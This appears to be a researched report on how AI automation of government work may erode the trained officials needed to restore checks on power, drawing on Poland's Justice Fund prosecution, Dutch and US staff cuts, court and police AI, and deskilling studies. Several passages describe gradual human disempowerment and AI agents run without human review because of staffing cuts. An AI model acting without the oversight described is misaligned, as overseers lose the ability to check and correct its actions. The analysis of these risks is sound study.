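# Loss of Trained Officials Through AI Automation as an Obstacle to Restoring Checks on Power

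## What is the claim, and why would restoring checks need trained officials?

Governments are giving artificial intelligence (AI) a growing share of the work that officials used to do, such as sorting applications, drafting decisions, preparing files for judges and searching police records. Most of the debate about this concerns errors, bias and accountability. A less familiar worry is that the loss of trained officials could prevent a country from restoring checks on power after a political crisis. Suppose a government disables the courts and auditors that could restrain it, and during the same years hands much of the state's work to AI systems. Voters then replace it with a government that wants to restore those checks. The new government will need skilled investigators, auditors, prosecutors, judges and clerks, but it may find that the skills have been lost because experienced officials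 retired and nobody trained successors for work that AI was doing. According to this argument, nobody would notice the loss until the skills were needed again.

Administrative capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions through staff who know how to register, pay, tax, inspect and audit. A tax office has it when its inspectors can spot fake invoices and collect what firms owe. Enforcement capacity is the ability to investigate, prosecute, judge and make rulings take effect, including against powerful people. It is typically found in places like the economic-crime section of a prosecutor's office. A state can have one capacity without much of the other. For example, it may pay every pension on time but be unable to bring a minister to trial.

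A check is an institution, such as a constitutional court or a national audit office, that can stop, correct or punish those who hold power. Rulers capture a check when they gain control over the people who run it or what those people may do. Restoration means making captured checks work again. For example, a prosecution service that used to take orders from a minister becomes able to charge that minister.

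Institutional memory is an organisation's knowledge of its cases, procedures and past mistakes, held partly in records and partly in people. In a court registry, it includes the files and the clerk's memory that two of them belong together. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully write down, so they pass it on by working together. For example, an auditor at a national audit office who has read grant files for twenty years may sense that somebody filled in a scoring sheet after the result was known. She could not teach this to a junior through a written manual, but she could by working through a few hundred files together.

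### Where the argument comes from

The broadest version of the claim comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose their influence over society without a sudden AI takeover. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens vote, work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and a government that depends on all this has reasons to educate people and grant them rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus, and those people can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue tax less and grow more independent of the people they govern. AI could weaken states' dependence on their citizens much further by supplying revenue, policing and administration without citizens' labour. Rulers would have another reason to adopt AI, since a system under firm control builds no power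 base of its own and raises no moral objections.

The same paper describes how, once people expect machines to take over a task, firms and individuals stop investing in the human skill before the machines can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. They describe it for the private economy, but a justice ministry deciding whether to pay for trainee posts faces much the same calculation.

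That argument is theoretical. It concludes that citizens lose leverage over a state that can manage without them, because the state has little reason to listen to them. The claim about trained officials is narrower and could be true even if that conclusion is false. Citizens might keep all their leverage and vote out the government that captured the courts, but the new government might still be unable to find enough people who can run a corruption case.

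In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025, University of Virginia law professor Michael Livermore argued that liberal democracy depends on friction inside government offices. Officials argue with one another, talk back to their superiors and drag their feet over decisions they oppose, which slows the state in carrying out a leader's will. Livermore uses "algocracy" for algorithms that support genuinely human institutions, and "algoarchy" for a state that has eliminated this resistance, so that authority flows uninterrupted from top to bottom. He thinks keeping a human in the loop does not prevent algoarchy, because control by isolated workers who click "approve" all day is human only in form. He accepts a good deal of automation in some functions, and thinks Albania's plan to let an AI system choose government suppliers may be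 defensible.

Livermore writes about restraining abuses of power while they are happening, but the clerks he describes also matter for restoring checks afterward. Someone who spends ten years clicking "approve" does not learn how to investigate in that time.

### Five premises

Put together, the argument has five premises. They can be true or false separately, and quite different evidence bears on each.

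1. Restoring checks takes trained people. A country that got its courts, auditors and prosecutors working again within a few years, with mostly inexperienced staff, would refute this.
2. Automation removes those people. The premise fails if services that rely heavily on AI keep their experts and go on training juniors, so that the staff still do the job well when someone switches the system off.
3. Nobody notices the loss while it builds up. Audits, staff surveys or exercises without the machine would count against this if they picked up the decline early enough for someone to act.
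4. Rebuilding is slow, meaning slower than the time a restoring government is likely to have, which is often a single term. Services that recovered from a purge or a collapse to a stated level of performance within four or five years would refute it.
5. AI cannot fill the gap. The counter-evidence would be a new government that used AI for the missing investigators' and clerks' work, on systems it had good reason to trust rather than ones still loyal to the previous leader.

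The strong conclusion, that the loss could block restoration without warning, needs all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about a one in three chance. The premises are not really independent, and two of them are in tension. If AI does an investigator's work well enough for a ministry to let the investigator go, it is not obvious why it could not do the same work for the next government. A defender of the argument has to explain why. The old rulers or a vendor might control the system, or AI might have taken over only the routine work through which juniors learned the rest of the job.

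Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, defends the premise about notice by drawing on the administrative history of imperial China. Emperors kept the right to decide, but the ministers and eunuchs who sorted and drafted the papers gained the working power. Niu expects AI systems that select documents and draft decisions to gain power in the same way, while humans still sign the decisions. In a comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024, those with higher state capacity and more digital administration tended to have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu suspects that smooth administrations contain their failures internally before anyone outside sees them. The same pattern would appear if capable states made fewer mistakes, and Niu offers the comparison only as a plausibility probe.

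### One prosecution, from audit to judgment

Restoring checks on power takes trained people, and the list of those needed is longer than one might guess. Poland provides an example. Law and Justice (PiS), a national-conservative party, governed the country from 2015 to 2023 and remade its justice system. In December 2023 a coalition under Donald Tusk took office and set out to undo the changes. Part of that effort is the prosecution of Zbigniew Ziobro, the former justice minister, over the Justice Fund, which exists to help victims of crime.

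The fund was set up in 2012 and is financed by payments that courts order offenders to make. The justice minister decides how to spend it, and a change in the law in 2017 added the vague purpose of "counteracting crime" to the original ones of helping victims and released prisoners. The Supreme Audit Office (NIK) audited the fund several times. In August 2021, as Notes from Poland (2021) reported, NIK announced that it had found weak or missing internal controls, arbitrary decisions and personal ties with organisations that received money, and it asked the Central Anticorruption Bureau to investigate. But Ziobro was prosecutor general as well as justice minister, so the prosecutors who might have taken up the case answered to him. A month before the announcement, he had applied to lift the immunity of NIK's president over alleged financial misconduct. The ministry dismissed the audit as part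 of an internal power struggle.

So in 2021 the skill was there and the check failed anyway. Trained people are plainly not enough.

In December 2023 a change of government replaced the person giving prosecutors their orders. By the end of April 2024 officers of the Internal Security Agency had searched the homes of four members of parliament, including Ziobro's, according to media reports cited in a letter from the Polish Ombudsman to the National Prosecutor (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2024). The letter asked for the legal basis of the searches and raised the complaint that they had violated parliamentary immunity. Such a search takes prosecutors who know what evidence they need, officers who can secure it, and someone who knows immunity law well enough to keep the evidence usable. Four and a half months is quick for a new government to do this, which suggests that the service already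 employed such people.

NIK's auditors went back to the fund in May 2024 and spent a year at the ministry and 22 recipients of grants. Their report, *Funkcjonowanie Funduszu Sprawiedliwości* (2026), put the money spent unlawfully, wastefully or for the wrong purpose at 268.4 million zloty. The audit shows some of what an auditor has to be able to do. The auditors compared the minutes of grant competitions with the evaluators' scoring sheets and found results that no sheet supported. The dates on some sheets suggested that someone had completed them after the competition ended. At least four bids scored too low to win until the ministry passed them to other evaluators, who gave them winning marks. One foundation, Profeto.pl, had spent more than 66 million zloty on a building that nobody can lawfully use until 2030 at the earliest, and to establish that the auditors had to understand building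 permits as well as accounts. They worked while prosecutors held part of the paperwork, some of the managers sat in pretrial detention and many witnesses refused to testify. They could also draw on institutional memory, in the form of NIK's earlier audits of the same fund.

Turning such findings into charges takes different skills. An auditor can report that money was misspent, but a prosecutor has to show which act by which person broke which law. In October 2025 Waldemar Żurek, the new justice minister and prosecutor general, asked parliament to lift Ziobro's immunity. Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors seek charges against ex-justice minister over fund use* (2025) reports that the 158-page motion listed 26 alleged crimes, including leading an organised criminal group that misused 150 million zloty (about €35 million). The alleged crimes also include buying Pegasus, an Israeli spyware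 program, with money meant for victims, according to Newsday. Ziobro denies breaking any law and says that Tusk's government is persecuting him, according to Týden.cz's *Polsko požádalo Spojené státy o vydání obžalovaného exministra spravedlnosti* (2026).

Piotr Woźniak, who leads the prosecutors' team on the fund, presented the motion to a parliamentary committee. He said the charges against Ziobro concerned competitions that the ministry had designed for chosen winners, not spending within his legal powers, Radio Kraków reported. Distinguishing the two takes someone who knows both criminal law and public finance, and it is easy to get slightly wrong. A Warsaw court later considered seven of the 26 alleged acts, those about poor supervision of subordinates, less probable than the rest.

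The lower house, the Sejm, lifted Ziobro's immunity in November 2025 in 26 separate votes, according to PAP's *Polish ex-justice minister stripped of parliamentary immunity*. On 5 February 2026 a court ordered his detention, and prosecutors issued a wanted notice the next day, according to the National Prosecutor's Office news page, *Aktualności Prokuratury Krajowej* (2026). By then he was in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government had given him protection. When Orbán lost power, Ziobro turned up in the United States.

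From this point the case has depended on people whom few would think of as guardians of the constitution. Prosecutors asked for a European Arrest Warrant in February. In July, before a regional court could deal with the request, it had to borrow the case files from the court of appeal, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sąd sądowi wypożyczył akta sprawy Ziobry. Sędzia Ptaszek mówi, co dalej* (2026). Somebody in a registry has to know where a file is, who may release it and what is waiting for it. The court then refused the warrant. On 27 July prosecutors instead sent the United States an extradition request, limited to 19 of the 26 charges because the court had doubts about the other seven. Rzeczpospolita's *Zbigniew Ziobro wróci z USA?* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The US Justice Department checks whether the request meets the terms of the treaty, a federal judge decides whether the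 law permits extradition, and, if it does, the secretary of state makes the final decision. A spokeswoman for the prosecutors expected the process to take anywhere from several months to several dozen months. On 1 December 2026 Żurek announced further requests, according to WP Wiadomości's *Żurek nie odpuszcza Ziobrze. Zapowiada kolejne wnioski do USA* (2026).

This work requires specialists, and it is slow even when it succeeds. Michał Kuczmierowski, who ran the state's strategic reserves under PiS, went to Britain, where police detained him in London in September 2024. A British court approved his extradition only on 1 December 2026, and he intends to appeal (Notes from Poland, *British court approves extradition of opposition-linked suspect to Poland*, 2026).

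Ziobro's trial has therefore not begun. Cases against less prominent people have moved further. In October 2025 prosecutors indicted eight people, including a member of parliament, over 16 million zloty from the fund, according to 300polityka (2025). Nasz Dziennik's *Ofiary politycznych rozrachunków* (2026), an article sympathetic to the defendants, reports that a former ministry official told a court in June 2026 that the case against her was purely political and aimed at putting Ziobro in prison. Such trials need judges who can trace a grant through accounts, expert witnesses on construction costs or software prices, and clerks to keep the record.

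After a verdict, someone such as a prison officer or bailiff still has to carry it out. The Justice Fund shows how badly this stage can go even when no officials have gone on strike or been purged. Money owed to the fund grew by 236.9 million zloty, or almost half, over the period that NIK audited. No one had set up the capacity to enforce these debts. The ministry had given no unit the job of improving collection, and each department treated the task as someone else's.

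### Obstacles of law and shortages of staff

Almost three years after the change of government, the former minister has not stood trial. A lack of skilled people does not explain this. One rough way to sort the obstacles is to ask whether twice as many experienced prosecutors, auditors and clerks would have removed them.

The investigation and the motion to lift immunity took about the first 22 months, and a bigger team might have finished them sooner. The 13 months since then have been taken up by a parliamentary vote, a detention order and its appeal, and the successive decisions of two foreign governments to let the suspect stay. More staff in Warsaw could have done little to speed up most of this.

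Court reform has met similar obstacles. PiS changed how Poland selects judges, and lawyers still dispute whether the judges appointed under the new system hold office validly. A law to settle the dispute needs the president's signature, and both presidents since 2023, Andrzej Duda and Karol Nawrocki, were elected with PiS's backing. Overriding a veto takes three fifths of the votes in the Sejm, which is 276 if all 460 members take part. The motions against Ziobro got fewer votes than that, between 248 and 261.

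The constitutional court (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) has been another obstacle. In September 2021 NIK's president asked it to review the rules that let the minister hand out grants at his discretion. More than three years later, the court unanimously upheld the provisions it ruled on and discontinued the rest of the case. The struggle over the court continues. YAC News, a small outlet, reported in *Tusk government moves against PiS-appointed tribunal chief* (2026) that the court's PiS-era president was suspended in October 2026 and police secured the building.

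Some of the trouble is partly legal and partly a matter of skill. Alongside the criminal case, members of the governing coalition want to bring Ziobro before the State Tribunal, a special court for holders of high office. In September 2026 they filed a corrected motion without the charge of leading a criminal group, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Koalicja wycofuje główny zarzut wobec Zbigniewa Ziobry. Wiadomo dlaczego* (2026). Rules limit what such a motion may contain, but getting it right the first time takes good lawyers.

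Poland seems to have kept most of its trained staff through the PiS years. The party put its own people in charge of the prosecution service and demoted or transferred some prosecutors, but it did not dismiss thousands of officials, as Turkey did after 2016. The quick searches of 2024 are consistent with this. But this is an inference from one investigation, and a count of experienced staff across courts and agencies before and after the PiS years would be much better evidence.

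Poland kept its trained officials, so its case cannot show what happens to a country that lost them. The closest the Polish case comes to a test is the justice ministry unit that runs the fund. NIK found that the unit had too few employees for the number of grants and nobody with the specialist knowledge to assess large building projects or expensive IT services. Three successive heads of the unit resigned in the first half of 2025, and a deputy was in charge when the audit ended.

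Working with this unit, the new minister ended discretionary grants in December 2024 by amending a ministerial regulation, which needs no vote in parliament. NIK had also wanted a precise legal list of the fund's tasks for years, but the ministry did not produce a concrete proposal, explaining that the day-to-day running of the fund took up its time. A council of experts that the minister had appointed to work out reforms held discussions but made no recommendations. Unspent money has been building up in the fund's account since 2024, and NIK warns that the ministry may be unable to build the staff it needs.

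This looks like a government that had the authority to restore checks but lacked the staff. The ministry's explanation is self-serving, and a change of mind played some part, since the ministry had begun work on a law to limit the fund to victims and former prisoners and then gave up the idea. The staff shortage also had nothing to do with AI. NIK had complained of the unit's weakness in earlier audits, while PiS was still in power. The case is real evidence that restoration can stall for lack of trained people, but it is limited to one unit in one ministry.

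### Officials who served the old rulers

Civil services have often served autocrats loyally, so it is fair to ask why their disappearance should count as a loss for checks on power. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, recall the ideal official of the German sociologist Max Weber, who carries out a superior's order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". They also describe the bargain behind this obedience, in which officials give up much of their freedom to decide in return for secure careers and little blame for what they do on instruction. Officials who accept that bargain will tend to work for whoever gives the instructions.

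The Justice Fund supports this, because manipulating its procedures took people who knew them well. According to NIK, ministry employees coached favoured applicants before the competitions opened, and managers in the fund's department, or staff they had picked for the purpose, suggested to evaluators which marks to change.

The objection seriously weakens the idea that officials restrain power simply by being there. If most officials comply most of the time, the friction that Livermore, writing in The Regulatory Review, values may be slight in the years when a country most needs it. The objection does less damage to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which requires only that officials might refuse. A ruler who worries that some officers might not obey is already under some restraint.

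It does much less harm to the claim about restoration, which depends on what officials can do. A new government that doubts its officials' loyalty can replace their leaders, change their orders and dismiss the worst of them, but only if the officials are still there. The obedience Weber described even helps here, since an official who carried out the last minister's orders without sharing his views will probably do the same for the next one. Officials who watched a department rig its competitions also know where to look for the proof.

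The reply is only partly right, because a government that removes many officials for their loyalties also loses their skills, as Albania found when it vetted its judges and prosecutors. Officials in a captured institution can also lose their skills while keeping their posts. A prosecutor who has spent eight years avoiding cases against ministers has had no practice in bringing them. Where this has happened alongside automation, it will be hard to tell afterwards whether capture or automation caused the loss of skill.

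Schmitz and Bryson do not think that AI has to weaken a civil service. Well-designed systems can keep complete, searchable records of who decided what, which would help later auditors. They would introduce AI only where humans remain clearly accountable, where the staff who use a system can verify that it works, and where it does not undermine the faithful execution of the law or the long-term stability that a civil service provides. But they warn that AI "efficiencies" may make an administration less resilient, and one of their safeguards is to keep enough employees "to absorb crises and turnover while maintaining institutional knowledge".

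## How far has AI replaced officials, court staff and police by late 2026?

AI can leave a future government short of trained officials only if it removes them or stops new ones from learning the work. Reports about AI in government often fail to distinguish between abolishing an official's post, keeping the official but having AI do part of the work, and setting a future savings target that a minister hopes AI will help to meet. By December 2026, officials in many countries were using AI for part of their work, and a few governments had announced job cuts that AI is supposed to make easier. There is much less evidence that governments have already cut posts because AI does the work.

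### The Netherlands

*Can AI replace government jobs?* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the Dutch plan as perhaps the most ambitious attempt yet to shrink a state's payroll with technology. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible for making central government more effective, sent the plan to parliament on 26 October 2026 in a letter titled *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (Dutch government, 2026). The cuts should save €900 million in 2027 and €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026). The government estimates that they will mean about 25,000 fewer full-time jobs. Central government had 160,000 at the end of 2025, so nearly 16 per cent would go over nine years.

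The planned Dutch job cuts exempt police and defence. Ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy will face the largest cuts, and some departments could lose 45 or even 60 per cent of their staff, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). The 60 per cent figure has been widely repeated, but it seems to describe a single organisation. EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026), a minor outlet's summary of the letter, puts others near 45 per cent and many at roughly 20 per cent. It adds that the largest reductions are partly due to temporary budgets running out, which would end those jobs whether or not AI could do the work.

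The government has not said how many of the 25,000 jobs AI is meant to replace, and it will not publish its goals and savings plans for AI until the first quarter of 2027. Van der Burg did cite AI as a reason for the cuts, pointing to non-binding motions in which parliament asked for a 20 per cent rise in government productivity through AI. A service that became 20 per cent more productive could do the same work with about 17 per cent fewer people, which is close to the size of the planned cut. But according to EconoTimes, the savings plan assumes a general efficiency gain of at most 0.5 per cent a year, or about 4.5 per cent over nine years, which would supply only a third of the money. The rest has to come from changing or ending some of the government's tasks. Van der Burg acknowledged that the government will have to choose what to do less of or stop doing (Darroch, 2026, *Van der Burg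 plans to use more AI*).

So most of the planned Dutch cut is a decision to have a smaller state. It still partly resembles Kulveit and colleagues' anticipatory disinvestment, because the government has decided how many jobs to cut before working out what AI will do.

Which jobs are cut matters for checks on power. An earlier savings target had asked ministers to spare inspectorates and implementing agencies where they could, but the new plan cuts both heavily. The government also wants to run far fewer policy evaluations than the roughly 400 it runs each year, and to reduce its 28 permanent advisory councils and about 150 advisory committees. Van der Burg wants to tighten the freedom of information law, arguing that many requests are too broad to answer. None of these measures affects the courts. But inspectors and evaluators practise some of the skills that NIK's auditors used on Poland's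 Justice Fund, and a ministry can lose those staff without automating anything if it orders fewer evaluations.

There are good reasons to doubt that the cuts will happen in full. Dutch central government staff grew by 41 per cent between 2018 and 2025, while successive cabinets promised to reduce them. The government's *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst* (2026), a letter by Van der Burg from May, reports that staff grew by another 2 per cent in 2025, although the departments' budgets already included a savings target. He took comfort that growth had slowed from 6 per cent in 2024. *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid*, published on the broadcaster's opinion site Joop, quotes the newspaper de Volkskrant's explanation that ministries find it hard to cut themselves and parliament asks ministers to do more rather than less. Earlier digitisation projects also failed to bring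 the expected savings, because new duties, extra capacity needs and contractors absorbed part of the gains.

Marieke Blom, chief economist of the Dutch bank ING, told Bloomberg that increased hiring had followed earlier cuts to the civil service. This suggests that governments hire again when they need people, so the loss may not be permanent. But a recovered headcount can hide a loss of experience, for example when a tax inspector with twenty years of practice leaves and a graduate replaces her three years later.

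In its *Reactie op adviezen deskundige overheid* (2026), published in October, the Dutch government promised that becoming smaller would not reduce the core knowledge it needs. It has cut the share of external contractors from 15.4 per cent at the end of 2024 to 13.1 per cent a year later, and State Secretary Eric van der Burg wants more specialists on permanent contracts so that their knowledge stays in the service. But he acknowledged to van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, that much of the savings target falls on the implementing agencies, and he argued that the state must invest before it can save. The savings will probably affect the tax office and the employment benefits agency, which are both already under strain.

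Parliament debated the plan in early December. According to Dagblad010's *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026), most parties wanted a more efficient government, several members said they did not know what that meant in practice, and an opposition member asked what the state would stop doing with fewer officials. Details of the cuts will follow in the spring budget update.

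### The United States

Bloomberg calculates that a cut on the Dutch scale would mean about 150,000 jobs in the United States. The federal workforce shrank by more than that in 2025 alone. The GovExec commentary *Federal workforce trauma is creating a stumbling block for AI adoption* reports that 348,219 people left federal employment that year and 116,912 joined, a net loss of about 231,000. It also cites a slightly higher net loss of nearly 238,000 from the Pew Research Center.

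As far as the totals show, politics caused most of this loss. The commentary lists attrition targets, planned layoffs and a hiring freeze, all under the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting drive that Elon Musk led. It does not divide the departures by cause, and many of these people would have retired or changed jobs in any year. But every cause it lists is a decision to employ fewer people, and automation is not among them, so AI's direct share of the American loss was probably very small.

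Recruitment fell too. The number of people joining dropped by 55.6 per cent in 2025, which implies that about 263,000 joined in 2024. A government can sometimes persuade recent leavers to return, but it cannot rehire juniors it never hired, who would have been its experienced investigators and auditors in the late 2030s.

The cuts have in turn become a reason to rely on AI with less supervision. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, rejected the usual advice to have a person check what an AI system does before it takes effect, known as keeping a human in the loop. He called this "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", and said AI tools should do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

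Rojas would give AI agents only minimal privileges, monitor networks continuously, and let agents run without a person only where an agency had a sound framework for managing risk. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, by contrast, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping humans involved. Rojas works in IT and security, so his remark is weak evidence about how the department decides on farm payments or food inspections. But it shows someone inside government saying clearly that staff left first and that AI has to fill the gap. If other agencies reason the same way, automation will not have caused the original loss of staff, but it will make that loss easier to tolerate and weaken the case for hiring again.

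It is harder to say how much work AI does in the federal government. The government's consolidated inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, according to *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, about half. They classed 445 as high-impact, meaning they can influence decisions that affect someone's legal position or material circumstances. Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of these.

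An inventory of this kind counts systems, so a chatbot that thousands of officials use every day and a small pilot in one office each count as one. It doesn't measure delegation, the share of a task left to the AI system, or the number of posts affected. Estimates of time saved come closer to measuring these. An official at the State Department estimates that its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average, or 5 per cent of a forty-hour week. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, plans to automate a million hours of work. If that means hours per year, it equals the working time of about 480 people.

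### Britain and France

Britain's civil service has grown by more than a third in a decade, to over 500,000 people. In March 2025 the government told departments to cut their administration budgets by 15 per cent by the end of the decade, and Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said about 10,000 posts could go. This was mainly a budget target. In October 2026 the Treasury announced £16 billion of efficiencies and savings, but according to The Straits Times it mentioned AI only occasionally and gave no figure for AI's contribution. The opposition Conservatives promise to reverse the growth in staff, and Reform UK says it would cut more.

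The British reorganisation most openly connected with AI is at the Department for Business and Trade. Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) criticised the department's "AI-enabled" restructure in July, arguing that reform should happen with staff and that change by stealth benefits nobody. The label shows that AI was part of the justification, but not that an AI system had taken over the work of the people affected.

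Forecasts of what AI could do in government far exceed what it does so far. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, estimated in 2024 that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. Critics objected that the institute had used AI to produce the estimate. Almost a tenth of English health trusts still had no electronic patient records in February 2025. In October 2026, the Environment Department's guidance still referred to Google Bard, a name Google had dropped almost three years earlier.

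In June 2026, after a ten-month trial, France announced that it would give all public sector workers an AI assistant. In the trial, the assistant cut the time officials spent writing by about 12 per cent and the time they spent summarising documents by 16 per cent. The French government says it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants.

Savings of this size do not directly abolish anyone's job, since an official who spends ten hours a week writing would gain only a little over an hour. But if twenty people in an office each save 5 per cent of their time, their manager can manage without filling the next vacancy. She would record a retirement and an unfilled post, not a job lost to AI. So AI may have reduced staffing even though no posts are officially recorded as lost to it. Comparing hiring in offices that adopted these tools early with hiring in similar offices that adopted them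 late would provide better evidence.

### Courts and police

In courts and police forces, AI has mostly taken over tasks without replacing judges or officers. The higher regional court in Stuttgart, Germany, used an assistant called OLGA, built with IBM, to group thousands of similar diesel emissions lawsuits by their features. Judges still decided the cases. China has built AI into its courts more than most countries have, but in December 2022 its Supreme People's Court limited AI to assisting judges and ruled out letting it decide cases. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in 2025, accepts AI for summarising text and advises against it for legal research, where a mistaken or invented precedent would do the most harm.

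These rules protect the judge's authority to decide, but they do much less to protect the work of court staff. A court can follow all of them while software transcribes hearings, sorts incoming cases and summarises files, which are tasks that used to teach clerks much of their trade.

For police, the most direct substitute is software that writes reports. Draft One, introduced in 2024 by the American body camera maker Axon, turns the sound from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer must complete and sign. Ian Adams and colleagues tested it that year in a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that it did not make report writing faster. Newer models may well do better, but the version tested gave the department no reason to employ fewer officers. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, and the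 pilot can sometimes establish that no patrol car needs to go.

The American inventory suggests that law enforcement is nonetheless a major user of AI in consequential decisions. The Justice Department, which includes the federal prosecutors, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the prison service, reported 114 high-impact uses and Homeland Security reported 55, together 38 per cent of the government's total. These counts do not distinguish between systems that help investigators search evidence and systems that have taken over judgments investigators used to make.

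Politics also slows replacement here. The Dutch government exempted the police from its cuts, and in Britain even proposals to limit trial by jury met fierce opposition. Exempting the police could make checks on power harder to restore, because governments that follow the Dutch example will keep the staff who enforce orders and lose some of those who inspect and evaluate. A ruler who had captured the state would probably exempt the police too.

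### Slow adoption and extra work

The best-known evidence against rapid replacement is a September 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD examined 200 uses of AI across 11 areas of government and concluded that governments' use of AI "trails the private sector" and that projects "often remain in pilot phases", The Straits Times reported. Adoption was slower in managing the civil service and evaluating policy, and the OECD blamed a shortage of skills, data that officials could not easily access, costs and old IT systems.

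That finding is more than a year old, and AI has improved a lot since then. France's expansion from a trial to every public worker shows how quickly a government can move beyond a pilot. But better models do not remove all the obstacles the OECD listed. A benefits office with records in four incompatible systems has much the same problem in 2026 as in 2025, although AI may now help fix it.

AI also creates work for governments, because citizens use it too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases in which demand on a public service surged and a credible source attributed the surge to AI. The paper calls this "agentic flooding", though in almost all the cases a person asks a chatbot to write a complaint, claim or objection and then submits it by hand. A letter that once took an evening to write, or meant paying a lawyer,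 now takes minutes. The service may receive more submissions, longer ones, or both.

Justice and legal services accounted for 19 of the 84 cases, more than any other area. The caseload of some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and pensions, rose by 55 per cent in 2025, and the courts attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims. In US federal courts, people who represent themselves have brought a growing share of cases since 2022, and these cases have become longer.

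It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues examined 2,288 services in 12 countries, and fewer than one in twenty met their criteria. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and in the other 26 only outside sources such as the press did. An agency with a backlog has an obvious interest in blaming chatbots rather than its own management, and some of the surges charted in the study did not begin around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about cause or the size of the effect. Their cases show that many services believe they face this problem, which is enough to affect how those services plan.

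In the short run, extra demand protects jobs, since a social court whose caseload has grown by half is unlikely to dismiss its clerks. Blom gave this demand as one reason to doubt the Dutch target, because AI may allow a government to employ fewer people while complaints written by AI create a need for more.

Governments can respond by hiring, by using AI to process the claims, or by discouraging people from submitting them, for example by charging fees or requiring them to appear in person. Schmitz and colleagues expect these measures to contain most floods of claims, and they expect discouraging claims to be by far the fastest. But discouraging claims also shuts out some people with good ones. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests because of a wave of AI-written ones. The fees would make it harder for citizens and journalists to find out what officials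 are doing. Hiring would increase the number of trained people, but it is slow and costs money that the Dutch and British governments are trying to save. A court that uses AI instead may keep all its clerks but still hand over much of the reading and sorting through which new clerks learn the job.

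## How do people and organisations lose work that a machine does for them?

A court that hands reading and sorting to AI can lose skill even if every clerk keeps her job. Experienced clerks may get worse at tasks they no longer do, which researchers call deskilling. New clerks may never learn those tasks, because AI has taken over the early part of the training pipeline, the real, supervised work through which juniors become experts. The registry as a whole may also lose know-how when routines fall out of use or staff leave, which economists call organisational forgetting. Almost all the measurements of these effects come from outside government, mainly from hospitals, cockpits, classrooms and factories.

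### Experienced people who stop practising

The best-known study of deskilling by AI concerns colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

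In the three months before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The study compares two periods, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors may have missed more. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, notes that the study does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting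 the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed between the periods, though one difference should have raised detection, because more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another published objection, that neither adenomas nor advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is persuasive for advanced adenomas, whose average number barely changed, but weaker for adenomas overall, because the drop from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination only just missed statistical significance.

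A Norwegian trial gives some reason to think that any such loss is temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

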